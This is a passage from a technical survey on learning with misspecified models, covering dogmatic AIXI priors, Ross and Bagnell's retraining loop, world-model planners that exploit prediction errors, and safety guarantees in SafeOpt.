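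The same is true of the seller who is certain that the high price never leads to a sale. One sale at that price would refute the belief, but the seller never tries the price because he considers a sale impossible. To remove such cases, Esponda and Pouzo define a perfect equilibrium. They require the learner to take every action with at least a small probability, and then let that probability shrink towards zero. In the example, the only perfect equilibrium in which the price doesn't depend on the last period is the one where the seller always charges the high price.

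### Does it help to suspect one's own models?

The players in these theories never wonder whether all their models are wrong. Formenti, in a master's thesis, studies players who do. Such a player starts from a model $q$ of what the others do and values an action $a$ at

$$\min_{\alpha}\{U(a,\alpha)+c(\alpha,q)\},$$

where $U(a,\alpha)$ is the expected payoff if the others really behave according to $\alpha$, and $c(\alpha,q)$ is a penalty that grows as $\alpha$ moves away from the model. A player with several models combines these values into one.

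In one of the thesis's examples, a risky action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and a safe action always pays 1/2. With a quadratic penalty, a player who distrusts their model values the risky action at only 1/4, even though the model is correct, and still values the safe action at 1/2. Formenti uses this to show that a Nash equilibrium in which players mix their actions need not be self-confirming for such players.

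Formenti requires every model that a player uses to predict the feedback exactly, which Berk–Nash equilibrium doesn't. This rules out errors on the path of play, but errors off the path remain, and suspicion doesn't lead the player to test them. The penalty is zero at the model itself, so a suspicious player never values an action more highly than the model does. The three-door learner would still value door 3 at no more than 0, and door 1 at its known reward of 5. Better feedback can help, since the thesis proves that the set of self-confirming outcomes never grows as feedback becomes more informative.

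### Would a prior that covers everything help?

Expanding the class to include every possible world ensures that it contains the truth, but can make it harder to learn anything from the data. In the example with signals a and b, suppose the agent allows signal a to have any frequency $\gamma$ in state A and $1-\gamma$ in state B. As Liang points out, an endless run of a's then fits state A with $\gamma=1$ and state B with $\gamma=0$ equally well. The agent no longer misfits the data, but it can't tell from the data alone which state it is in.

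Even a learner whose set covers every possibility can fail to correct an error about the results of actions it never takes. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some prior probability and maximises its expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some such priors, which they call dogmatic, make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, even a bad one.

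The construction starts from any prior $\xi$ that covers all computable environments, and any computable policy $\pi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability. But as long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior predict every observation equally well, so their relative weights never change. The agent keeps assigning the disaster probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

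With rewards between 0 and 1 and values on the same scale, a deviation has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent starts out 99% sure that deviating leads to disaster, and a million steps later its confidence is the same. It follows $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. A robot with such a prior built around the road would expect 1/2 from the road and never try the shortcut. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by giving each environment a much more probable variant that punishes deviations.

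Some broad priors are not dogmatic. The theorem shows only that a prior can cover everything and still be dogmatic. The agent's prior allows for the possibility that the agent is wrong, as long as the true environment is computable, but the agent has no reason to explore. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration or optimism, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from $\xi$, so the agent is likely to deviate eventually. The first positive reward after that refutes $\nu$. If the disaster is real, the agent learns this too late to avoid it.

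Optimism works less well with a class this broad. Whatever has happened so far, some computable environment fits it and gives the maximum reward forever after the next untried step. For the robot at the welded gate, there is always such an environment in which the next push opens the gate, so a fully optimistic robot would keep pushing even if it discounted future rewards. To stop, it has to drop environments it considers too improbable, and the true environment may be among them.

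## Does retraining on the planner's own plans correct the model?

A learner can collect data about its model's errors by carrying out the plans it makes with the model, recording what happens and refitting the model. This loop should be good at finding errors that overstate value, because the planner tends to choose plans that lead to them. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the loop succeeds. Their guarantee holds even if no model in the class is correct, and the learner needs no confidence set because it plans with the best-fitting model.

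### The mismatch factor

Ross and Bagnell start with a procedure they call batch learning. The learner collects all its data first, then fits a model, then plans. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that comes from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ would spend there, with later steps counting for less. The mismatch factor of the policy is

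$$c(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},$$

so it measures how much more often the policy visits a place than the data did, at the place where this ratio is largest.

Suppose the delivery robot's records come from a cautious driver. Of every 100 steps, 97 are on the road, 2 are on the shortcut and 1 is digging. A policy that always takes the shortcut spends about two thirds of its steps on the shortcut and one third digging, so its mismatch factor is about 33. Suppose also that the model puts the chance of mud at 0 when it is really 1/4. Ross and Bagnell measure the error at a state and action by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, which gives 0.5 at the shortcut. The average error is 0.01 over the cautious driver's records, but 0.33 over the shortcut policy's steps.

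The bound for batch learning compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error on the training data, and $\eta$ the amount by which $\pi'$ outscores $\hat\pi$ in the model, which is zero or less if the planner found the model's best policy. In terms of reward (Ross and Bagnell use costs), the bound is

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\eta+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,\kappa\,\varepsilon,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

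where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. To see where it comes from, write $\hat V$ for values in the learned model and split the loss:

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\hat\pi}=(V^{\pi'}-\hat V^{\pi'})+(\hat V^{\pi'}-\hat V^{\hat\pi})+(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}).$$

The middle bracket is $\eta$. The last bracket is the disappointment from the analysis of optimism, and the simulation lemma bounds it by $\kappa/2$ times the average error along $\hat\pi$'s trajectories. That average is at most $c(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon$. The first bracket is the amount by which the model undervalues the other policy, and the same argument bounds it by $\kappa/2$ times $c(\pi')\,\varepsilon$.

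No learner can do much about $c(\pi')$. If the data hardly cover what a good policy does, the learner has no grounds for choosing that policy. Ross and Bagnell regard $c(\hat\pi)$ as the real defect of batch learning, because nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will pick. They also expect it to be large in practice, because the model may badly underestimate the cost of states where data are scarce, and the planner then seeks out those states. An exploiting planner is one whose search favours plans that score well because the model is wrong about them, and $c(\hat\pi)$ measures how far the data allow such exploitation.

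Collecting data uniformly keeps every mismatch factor at or below the number of state-action pairs, which is 3 for the robot but 3,000 for the simulated taxi (500 states and six actions). But uniform collection is often impossible, because it requires being able to put the system into any state.

### Half from the planner, half from elsewhere

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is a loop, which they adapted from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for imitating an expert.

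1. The learner plans with its current model, which gives a policy.
2. It collects a fixed number of real transitions. For each one it tosses a coin. On heads, it runs the current policy, stops at a random time and records the last transition. On tails, it draws a state and an action from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$ and records what happens next.
3. It updates the model, in the simplest version by refitting it to all the data from every round.
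4. It returns to the first step.

The exploration distribution might come from an expert's demonstrations, an existing policy that the designer wants to improve, or states near a path the system should follow.

After many rounds, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\bar\eta+c(\pi')\,\kappa\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}).$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the average planning error over the rounds. The class error $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average error that any single model in the class can achieve on the combined data. The learning error $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ shrinks towards zero with more rounds if the update rule is "no-regret", meaning that its average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

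The bound on disappointment no longer contains the factor $c(\hat\pi)$, so it doesn't depend on how well someone guessed where the planner would go. Half the data in each round now come from the policy whose disappointment it limits. If the model's average error is $e_\pi$ on that half and $e_\nu$ on the exploration half, its error on the whole round is $(e_\pi+e_\nu)/2$. The two outer brackets of the split add up to at most $\frac{\kappa}{2}\big(e_\pi+c(\pi')\,e_\nu\big)$. Since a mismatch factor is never below 1, this is at most $c(\pi')\,\kappa$ times the error on the round.

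The factor $c(\pi')$ remains, and the exploration half is meant to keep it small. Running the current policy tests the model's predictions along the planner's chosen route, but it provides no evidence that another route is better than the model predicts. Optimism can provide that evidence when the confidence set still allows the other route to be good. Here, the designer has to provide it by choosing a $\nu$ that covers the states good policies visit.

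The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the model is very accurate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is 9,900, while the highest possible value is 100. Even if $c(\pi')$ is 1 and the planning is perfect, the average error has to be at most about 0.0001 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one drawn from it at random. It extends to the last policy only if the policies eventually stop changing much, although Ross and Bagnell found that the last one usually did about as well.

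Planning from scratch in every round can take a lot of computation. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting from the previous round's policy, since the model often changes little between rounds. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) splits the performance difference in another way, so that the learner needs only a policy with a small disadvantage, according to the model, at the states the comparison policy visits in the real environment. The learner doesn't have to find the best policy in its model.

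### A good policy or a visible misfit

Ross and Bagnell conclude that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the combined data, in which case the designer needs a better class. In batch learning, by contrast, a model can fit the training data well and still lead to a bad policy.

The robot's models all put the chance of digging free at one in two, when it is really one in ten. Its planner recommends the shortcut, and about 71% of the steps on that route are digging. The error at each of those steps is 0.8, so the average error on the planner's half of the data stays at about 0.57 however long the loop runs. The loop doesn't give the robot a better model, because the class contains no better one, but it does produce a large error that a designer can see.

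The three-door learner with the models (0,0) and (9,0) shows what the half of the data drawn from $\nu$ adds. Suppose each prize is in a room behind its door, so that an error about a prize is an error about where the door leads. The true prizes are (0,8), and the learner soon settles on door 1. If $\nu$ picks each door a third of the time, a sixth of the combined data comes from door 3, and every model is wrong about all of it. If $\nu$ comes from an expert who always opens door 1, the combined data soon contain nothing that contradicts (0,0). The measured error is then almost zero, and the learner's policy is good only in comparison with policies that the expert's data cover. For the policy of opening door 3, $c(\pi')$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

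So a low error on the combined data is reassuring only to the extent that the exploration distribution covers whatever the model might undervalue. Choosing that distribution takes outside knowledge. Reward-free exploration can replace some of that knowledge, but it requires many more episodes.

The even balance also matters. Ross and Bagnell warn that if exploration data make up only a small share of the total, the model can fit the planner's data at their expense. In the linear bandit with predictions of $3\theta$ for A and $\theta$ for B and true rewards of 2 and 3, the fit's average squared error is only about 0.005 after one trial of B and a thousand of A. Now suppose that half the data always come from picking A and B equally often, so that B supplies a quarter of the total. The best fit is then $\theta=0.75$, with an average squared error of 1.3. The learner still prefers A, but the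 error stays large enough to show that the model is wrong.

### A helicopter and a humanoid

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop with linear models on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect a step late, which no model based on the current state alone can represent. For hovering, the learner collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 with it. In a harder manoeuvre, the helicopter had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre, and the learner collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds.

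The experiments used three exploration distributions: states and controls scattered around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the loop did better than batch learning with all three distributions on every task. In the hovering tasks, batch learning did well with only one of the three, whereas the loop did well with any of them and outperformed the expert. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from the hover, into states where the expert's linear model was less accurate, while the loop fitted its model to the states its policy visited.

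The comparison also included a 2005 method by Abbeel and Ng, which collects data from the expert in the first round and from its own current policy in every later round. Its performance improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert demonstrations after the first round. If every round collects the same amount of data, expert data makes up only 2% of the total by round 50. Abbeel and Ng had proved that their method matches the expert, but their proof assumes that the model class contains the true system.

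The same approach has since worked on real robots with far larger models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained it entirely inside a world model that generates camera images, and the policies soon learned to exploit the model's errors. In one rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

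The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did not move, and trained the model further on the recordings. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to 16.5 hours of unstructured play. Images generated before and after the added training show that the two tricks no longer work in the patched model, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Amigo and colleagues don't report a success rate for a policy from the unpatched model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

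Their method is much like Ross and Bagnell's. Each round trained the model on the play data and all the data from the exploiting policies, so most of the data still came from outside the planner. Operators wearing headsets also moved around inside the model to look for regions it got wrong, and the researchers collected more real data for those regions.

### Which new data help most?

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, compared several ways to collect a fixed amount of new data. In their simulation, a robot pushes a block across a table, and a video model predicts the result of each push. The robot took its default action in 99.5% of the original clips. The researchers added 300 clips, retrained the model and measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

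| Source of the 300 new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| The original behaviour | 0.38 |
| Actions about which the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The action that the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| All actions equally often | 0.31 |
| Actions that the original data lack | 0.30 |

Testing the action the model rates highest removes more than half of the regret, and spreading the clips over all actions removes slightly more. Kim and colleagues point out that uniform collection does well here because almost every action lacked data, and that it becomes wasteful when only some do. They didn't try an even mixture of planner data and exploration data, so the experiment supports using each kind of data, as Ross and Bagnell do, but not the proportions.

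Collecting data where the model was most uncertain did no better than repeating the original behaviour. Kim and colleagues explain that a video model can have low uncertainty about actions that are rare in its training data. An excluded error presents the same problem, because the model has no uncertainty there that would lead the learner to check.

### When better predictions don't give better plans

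Two recent papers examine planners that use a single trained model and treat its predictions as correct. These planners have no confidence set, so their failures come from relying on a wrong best guess and do not test optimism.

In both, a fixed network called an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions that minimizes the predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state.

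A gradient-based planner starts with random actions, calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost, and adjusts them all to lower it. A sampling-based planner instead tries many action sequences. The most common method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), typically draws 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws 300 new ones that resemble those 30, and repeats.

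In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied DINO-WM, a world model trained on recorded trajectories. Gradient-based planning leads the model into latent states unlike any in those recordings. In a block-pushing task, its prediction errors were larger on the planner's trajectories than on the recorded ones. In a maze, the cost it predicted for a gradient-based plan differed from the cost in the simulator, but for CEM's plans, the two costs were almost the same.

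Researchers have tried two remedies. Online world modelling retrains the model in a loop: the planner produces a plan, the simulator shows where the plan really leads, and the model trains on the result. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator.

1. Take a recorded step, with its latent state, action and next latent state.
2. Find a small change to the state and action that sharply increases the model's prediction error, using one step along the gradient and a fixed limit on the size of the change.
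3. Train the model to predict the original next state from the altered state and action.

The table gives success rates over 50 trajectories when the agent can replan after each step. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In PointMaze, a ball has to get through a maze, and in Wall, the agent has to find the door between two rooms.

| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, retrained on own plans | Gradient-based, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
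|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped in the maze and made no difference in the other two tasks. In the results without replanning from the paper's first version, retraining left PushT about the same (54% before, 52% after), lowered PointMaze from 24% to 14% and raised Wall from 10% to 18%. Adversarial training raised PushT to 82%, PointMaze to 70% and Wall to 34%.

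In PushT, retraining made the model at least as accurate on the planner's trajectories as on recorded ones, but the success rate with replanning stayed at 76%. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the predicted cost. A gradient-based planner follows the slope of the cost surface, and it gets stuck or wanders off if the surface is full of small dips and flat stretches. Retraining corrects the predictions along the paths the planner took, while adversarial training smooths the surface around the recorded paths. Their plots for PushT show a broader basin around the best plan after adversarial training.

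This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which has a separate term, $\bar\eta$, for planning error. A planner that gets stuck in a dip hasn't found a nearly optimal policy in its model, so $\bar\eta$ can be large even if the model is accurate. The retraining loop also left out their safeguard of mixing in a fixed share of the original data, and trained only on the planner's corrected trajectories.

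Adversarial training adds no evidence about the world. Its third step uses the outcome of the original action as the target, so the model learns that a slightly different action has the same result. This is a reasonable assumption for most small changes, but it may be false at the edge of a doorway. No amount of adversarial training can teach the model what a very different action would do.

### Searching longer and doing worse

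Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that CEM can do worse the longer it searches, although it looks reliable in the experiments above. They used DINO-WM on 148 problems from the Wall task and, after every iteration, ran CEM's current plan in the simulator from the problem's starting state. After 11 iterations, 56% of the plans succeeded. Only 39% did after 30 iterations, the usual number, and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

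A selection effect explains this. Some plans get a low predicted cost because they work, and others because the model is wrong about them. In early iterations the candidates differ a lot in quality, so the ranking mostly reflects real differences. Later, the surviving candidates are all predicted to do well, and more of the difference between their predicted costs comes from model error. Tian and colleagues measured this by carrying out 50 candidates from one iteration. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20.

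They then counted how often a planner found a working plan at some iteration but ended with one that failed. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the share of solved problems lost this way ranged from 0 to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. The table shows some of these combinations. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is another sampling-based planner, which averages its candidates, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

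| Task | Model | Planner | Solved problems lost by the end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | LeWM | CEM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

The two papers' findings on sampling-based planners seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues cite the other paper for describing CEM as comparatively robust to model error. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of task. CEM's predicted and simulated costs matched closely in PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no losses with DINO-WM. They found none with that model in PushT either, but did in Wall. The two papers' results in Wall are closer than they look. Tian and colleagues measured a 39% success rate, and Parthasarathy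 and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could reproduce only 32% for CEM without replanning, although the original DINO-WM paper reports 74%.

Replanning hides much of the problem. The standard test for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. CEM succeeds 88% of the time with a second plan, but a second plan helps little if the first attempt can do lasting harm.

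### Can the model recognise its own bad plans?

An obvious safeguard is to reject plans that are unusual for the model. Tian and colleagues tested how well several such scores separated plans that failed from plans that still worked, using problems that CEM had solved at some iteration. A result of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

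These scores all depend on the predicted trajectory, which the planner has optimized to look successful. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image is. Checking the actions helps a little more. Some of the failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data, and limiting actions to the usual range cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the share stayed at 16% because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted incorrectly.

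Carrying out a plan exposes the failure, so a retraining loop would collect the right experiences, but it also has to record them correctly. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the actual change in position, even though its error on held-out data is normal. As a result, the planner chooses actions that are too large.

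Correcting the positions with the simulator and training the model a little further raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same extra training on the original positions had almost no effect. On a subset of 50 problems, it gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 84% for the corrected positions. The network could therefore represent the truth, so this error doesn't come from a misspecified model class. Any confidence set built from the faulty records would shrink around the wrong value as more of them were added.

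The faulty positions may also explain an odd result in the earlier paper. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained on the same released Wall recordings. With CEM and no replanning, the model retrained on simulator rollouts succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 32% for the original model and 30% after adversarial training. The rollouts would bring in correct positions, while adversarial training would reuse the faulty ones, but nobody has tested this explanation.

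### Steering the planner instead of correcting the model

Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the model unchanged. They train a small network $g$ on real recordings to infer the actions that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, their round-trip check applies $g$ to the states the model predicts and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones.

These world models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. A robot that goes two steps left and then three right ends up where it would after three right and then two left. So $g$ estimates only the sum of the actions in each block. In TwoRoom, a task much like Wall, $g$ predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the five separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

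For a plan with $K$ blocks $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and predicted states $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_{K+1}$, the mismatch is

$$r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|g(\hat z_k,\hat z_{k+1})-\text{sum}(a_k)\big\|^2.$$

The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus $\lambda r$, where the weight $\lambda$ adjusts for the scale of the two terms. Suppose the model prefers a plan that fails to one that works. The check reverses the order if

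$$\lambda\,(r_{\text{fails}}-r_{\text{works}})>\hat c_{\text{works}}-\hat c_{\text{fails}},$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost. The failing plan has to be less consistent with its own prediction, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

Without replanning, the check raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, while adding at most 3.1% to planning time. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, the success rate rose from 56% to 94%. With replanning, the gain was still 11 percentage points on Cube but only 1 on Wall.

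Planners that rarely lost a solution didn't benefit, and some did worse. CEM's success rate fell from 67% to 52% in PushT with JEPA-WM, and from 100% to 92% in PointMaze with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the share of lost problems on about 50 examples, and using the check only where that share is high. The check also suits tasks in which the effects of actions add up. On the two-joint arm, where they don't, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

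This repair corrects none of the model's errors. If a failing plan uses actions that agree with the model's false prediction, $r$ is small and the plan passes. Comparing several models can miss errors in a similar way. Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors and penalised plans on which the five disagreed, which resembles pessimism over a small set of models. This raised success on Wall to 61%, lower than with the round-trip check. The extra predictors presumably learned from the same faulty positions, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect an error that all five share.

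People can supply knowledge that the recordings lack. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) show people rollouts generated by a model, ask which look more plausible, and train the model on the answers, focusing mostly on places where the model is uncertain. In several simple simulated environments, this reduced exploitation of the model's errors without any new data from the environment. A person would notice a box that jumps into a robot's hand, but an agent that moves half as far as it should is harder to spot. Kim and colleagues also found that, across any one model's decisions, the visual quality of the predicted video was almost unrelated to the quality of the decision.

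## What happens when the excluded error concerns safety?

A retraining loop finds a model's errors by carrying out plans that fail. That is acceptable when a robot misses an object it tries to grasp, but not when a failed plan wrecks the machine or injures someone. Researchers study this problem in safe Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function, such as the best settings for a robot's controller, in few trials. In the safe version, the learner may try only inputs it is confident are safe.

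### How SafeOpt decides what to try

The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and others introduced in 2015. Suppose the delivery robot has a steering setting $x$ between 0 and 3. Each test drive gives a noisy measurement of a score $f(x)$ for how well the robot stays on the road, and a true score below $h=2$ means it drives off the road. The designer wants to find the setting with the highest score without ever trying one whose true score is below 2.

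1. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This statistical method gives a best guess $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting, tried or untried. The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which determines how similar the scores at two settings should be.
2. It computes a lower bound $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$, and keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with earlier ones.
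3. It extends the safe set. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most the score can change per unit of $x$. A new setting $x'$ counts as safe if some setting $x$ already in the safe set satisfies $\ell(x)-L|x-x'|\ge h$.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could be the best one and settings where a high score would make the safe set larger. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval, then returns to the first step.

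If the lower bound at setting 1 is 5 and $L$ is 10, every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe, because the score there is at least $5-10\times0.3=2$, the safety threshold. If the upper bound at 1.3 is 6, a score that high would extend the safe set to 1.7, so 1.3 is worth trying. SafeOpt therefore uses the pessimistic lower bound to decide which settings are safe and the optimistic upper bound to estimate what it might gain from trying them.

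The learner needs at least one safe setting to start from. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several separate safety limits and used it to tune a quadrotor's controller. They note that designers can often get a safe but mediocre starting point from a simulation or from knowledge of the field, and that the learner can aim only for the best setting it can reach safely. If all the settings between 1.8 and 2 are unsafe, a SafeOpt learner with valid bounds that starts at 1 never reaches 2.5, however good it is.

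### Which errors do the damage?

When only reward was at stake, under-valuing errors were the more troublesome excluded errors because they could go undetected and reduce reward forever. A safety limit makes over-valuing errors the more troublesome ones.

Suppose every curve between SafeOpt's bounds gives setting 1.3 a score above 2, but its true score is 1. This error understates the danger, and it is revealed when the robot tries the setting and drives off the road. Now suppose every curve gives setting 1.5 a score below 2, but its true score is 8. This error overstates the danger, so the robot never tries the setting. It loses some performance, but nobody gets hurt.

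A model error can't cause a violation if the bounds allow for it. If at least one curve between the bounds correctly puts the setting 1.3 below 2, the lower bound there is also below 2, and with a correct $L$ the learner has no valid grounds for adding the setting to the safe set. While optimism required the predicted value of the best plan to be high enough, safety requires the lower bounds to be low enough at every input the learner relies on, because a single failure can be the accident that the method is meant to prevent.

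### How wide do the bounds have to be?

The width of the bounds depends on $\beta$, which many implementations set to 2, 3 or 4. For a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process, two standard deviations cover the true value at any one input about 95% of the time. SafeOpt's guarantee requires much more, since the bounds must hold at all inputs and in all rounds at once, for a fixed function that was not drawn from the process.

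Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that does ensure this with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\Big(I+\frac{K_t}{\lambda}\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

The first term, $B$, is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how tall and uneven the function is. The second term allows for noise. In it, $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance the Gaussian process assumes, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs tried so far.

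The norm is large if the function takes large values, or if it changes a lot between inputs that the kernel treats as similar. Suppose the kernel value for two inputs is 0.99, where 1 would mean identical. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm of about 1. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 14. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, after the space of functions that the kernel defines.)

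If the norm is 10, a valid $\beta$ is above 10, more than five times the usual 2. To test the usual value, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, all taken between 0 and 1, and checked whether the bounds with $\beta=2$ contained the whole function.

The bounds failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, so the bounds must have failed rarely for many functions and most of the time for others. The test is also hard because three quarters of the interval contains no data. Far from any data, the bounds return to −2 and 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach values up to 10.

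SafeOpt moves outwards from its data in small steps, so not every failed bound leads to an accident. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value.

| How $\beta$ was set | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
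|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula with $B=2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula with $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula with $B=20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the margin above the safety threshold at the setting the learner recommends, as a share of the largest possible margin. With $\beta=2$, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit. None did when $\beta$ was calculated from the formula with the correct norm. But the formula is only as reliable as the value of $B$ used in it. With $B$ set to 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit, although the designer had asked for a failure probability of at most 1%.

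The averages are much lower than the worst cases, which may explain why SafeOpt with a guessed $\beta$ has worked well in practice, including in robotics. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that such versions of the algorithm are cautious but lack the hard safety guarantee that is the reason for using SafeOpt. As with the overly narrow intervals in bandits, most runs go well, and the designer can't tell in advance which function will make a run go badly.

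### Why can't an engineer look up the norm?

Engineers often know how large a quantity can get and how fast it can change, but neither fact gives an upper limit on the norm. With the usual kernels, the function's largest value is only a lower limit. Measurements don't give an upper limit either, because two functions can agree at every tested input and differ greatly elsewhere.

The norm also depends on the kernel. With a kernel that varies over longer distances, the same function may have a much larger norm, or an infinite one. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm, such as a sum over the function's frequencies that gives more weight to fast oscillations. These expressions help mathematicians understand what the norm penalises, but the researchers found none that converts realistic prior knowledge into a number. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and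 its ramifications for control*, a later summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say that deriving an upper limit on the norm from typical engineering knowledge is currently impossible.

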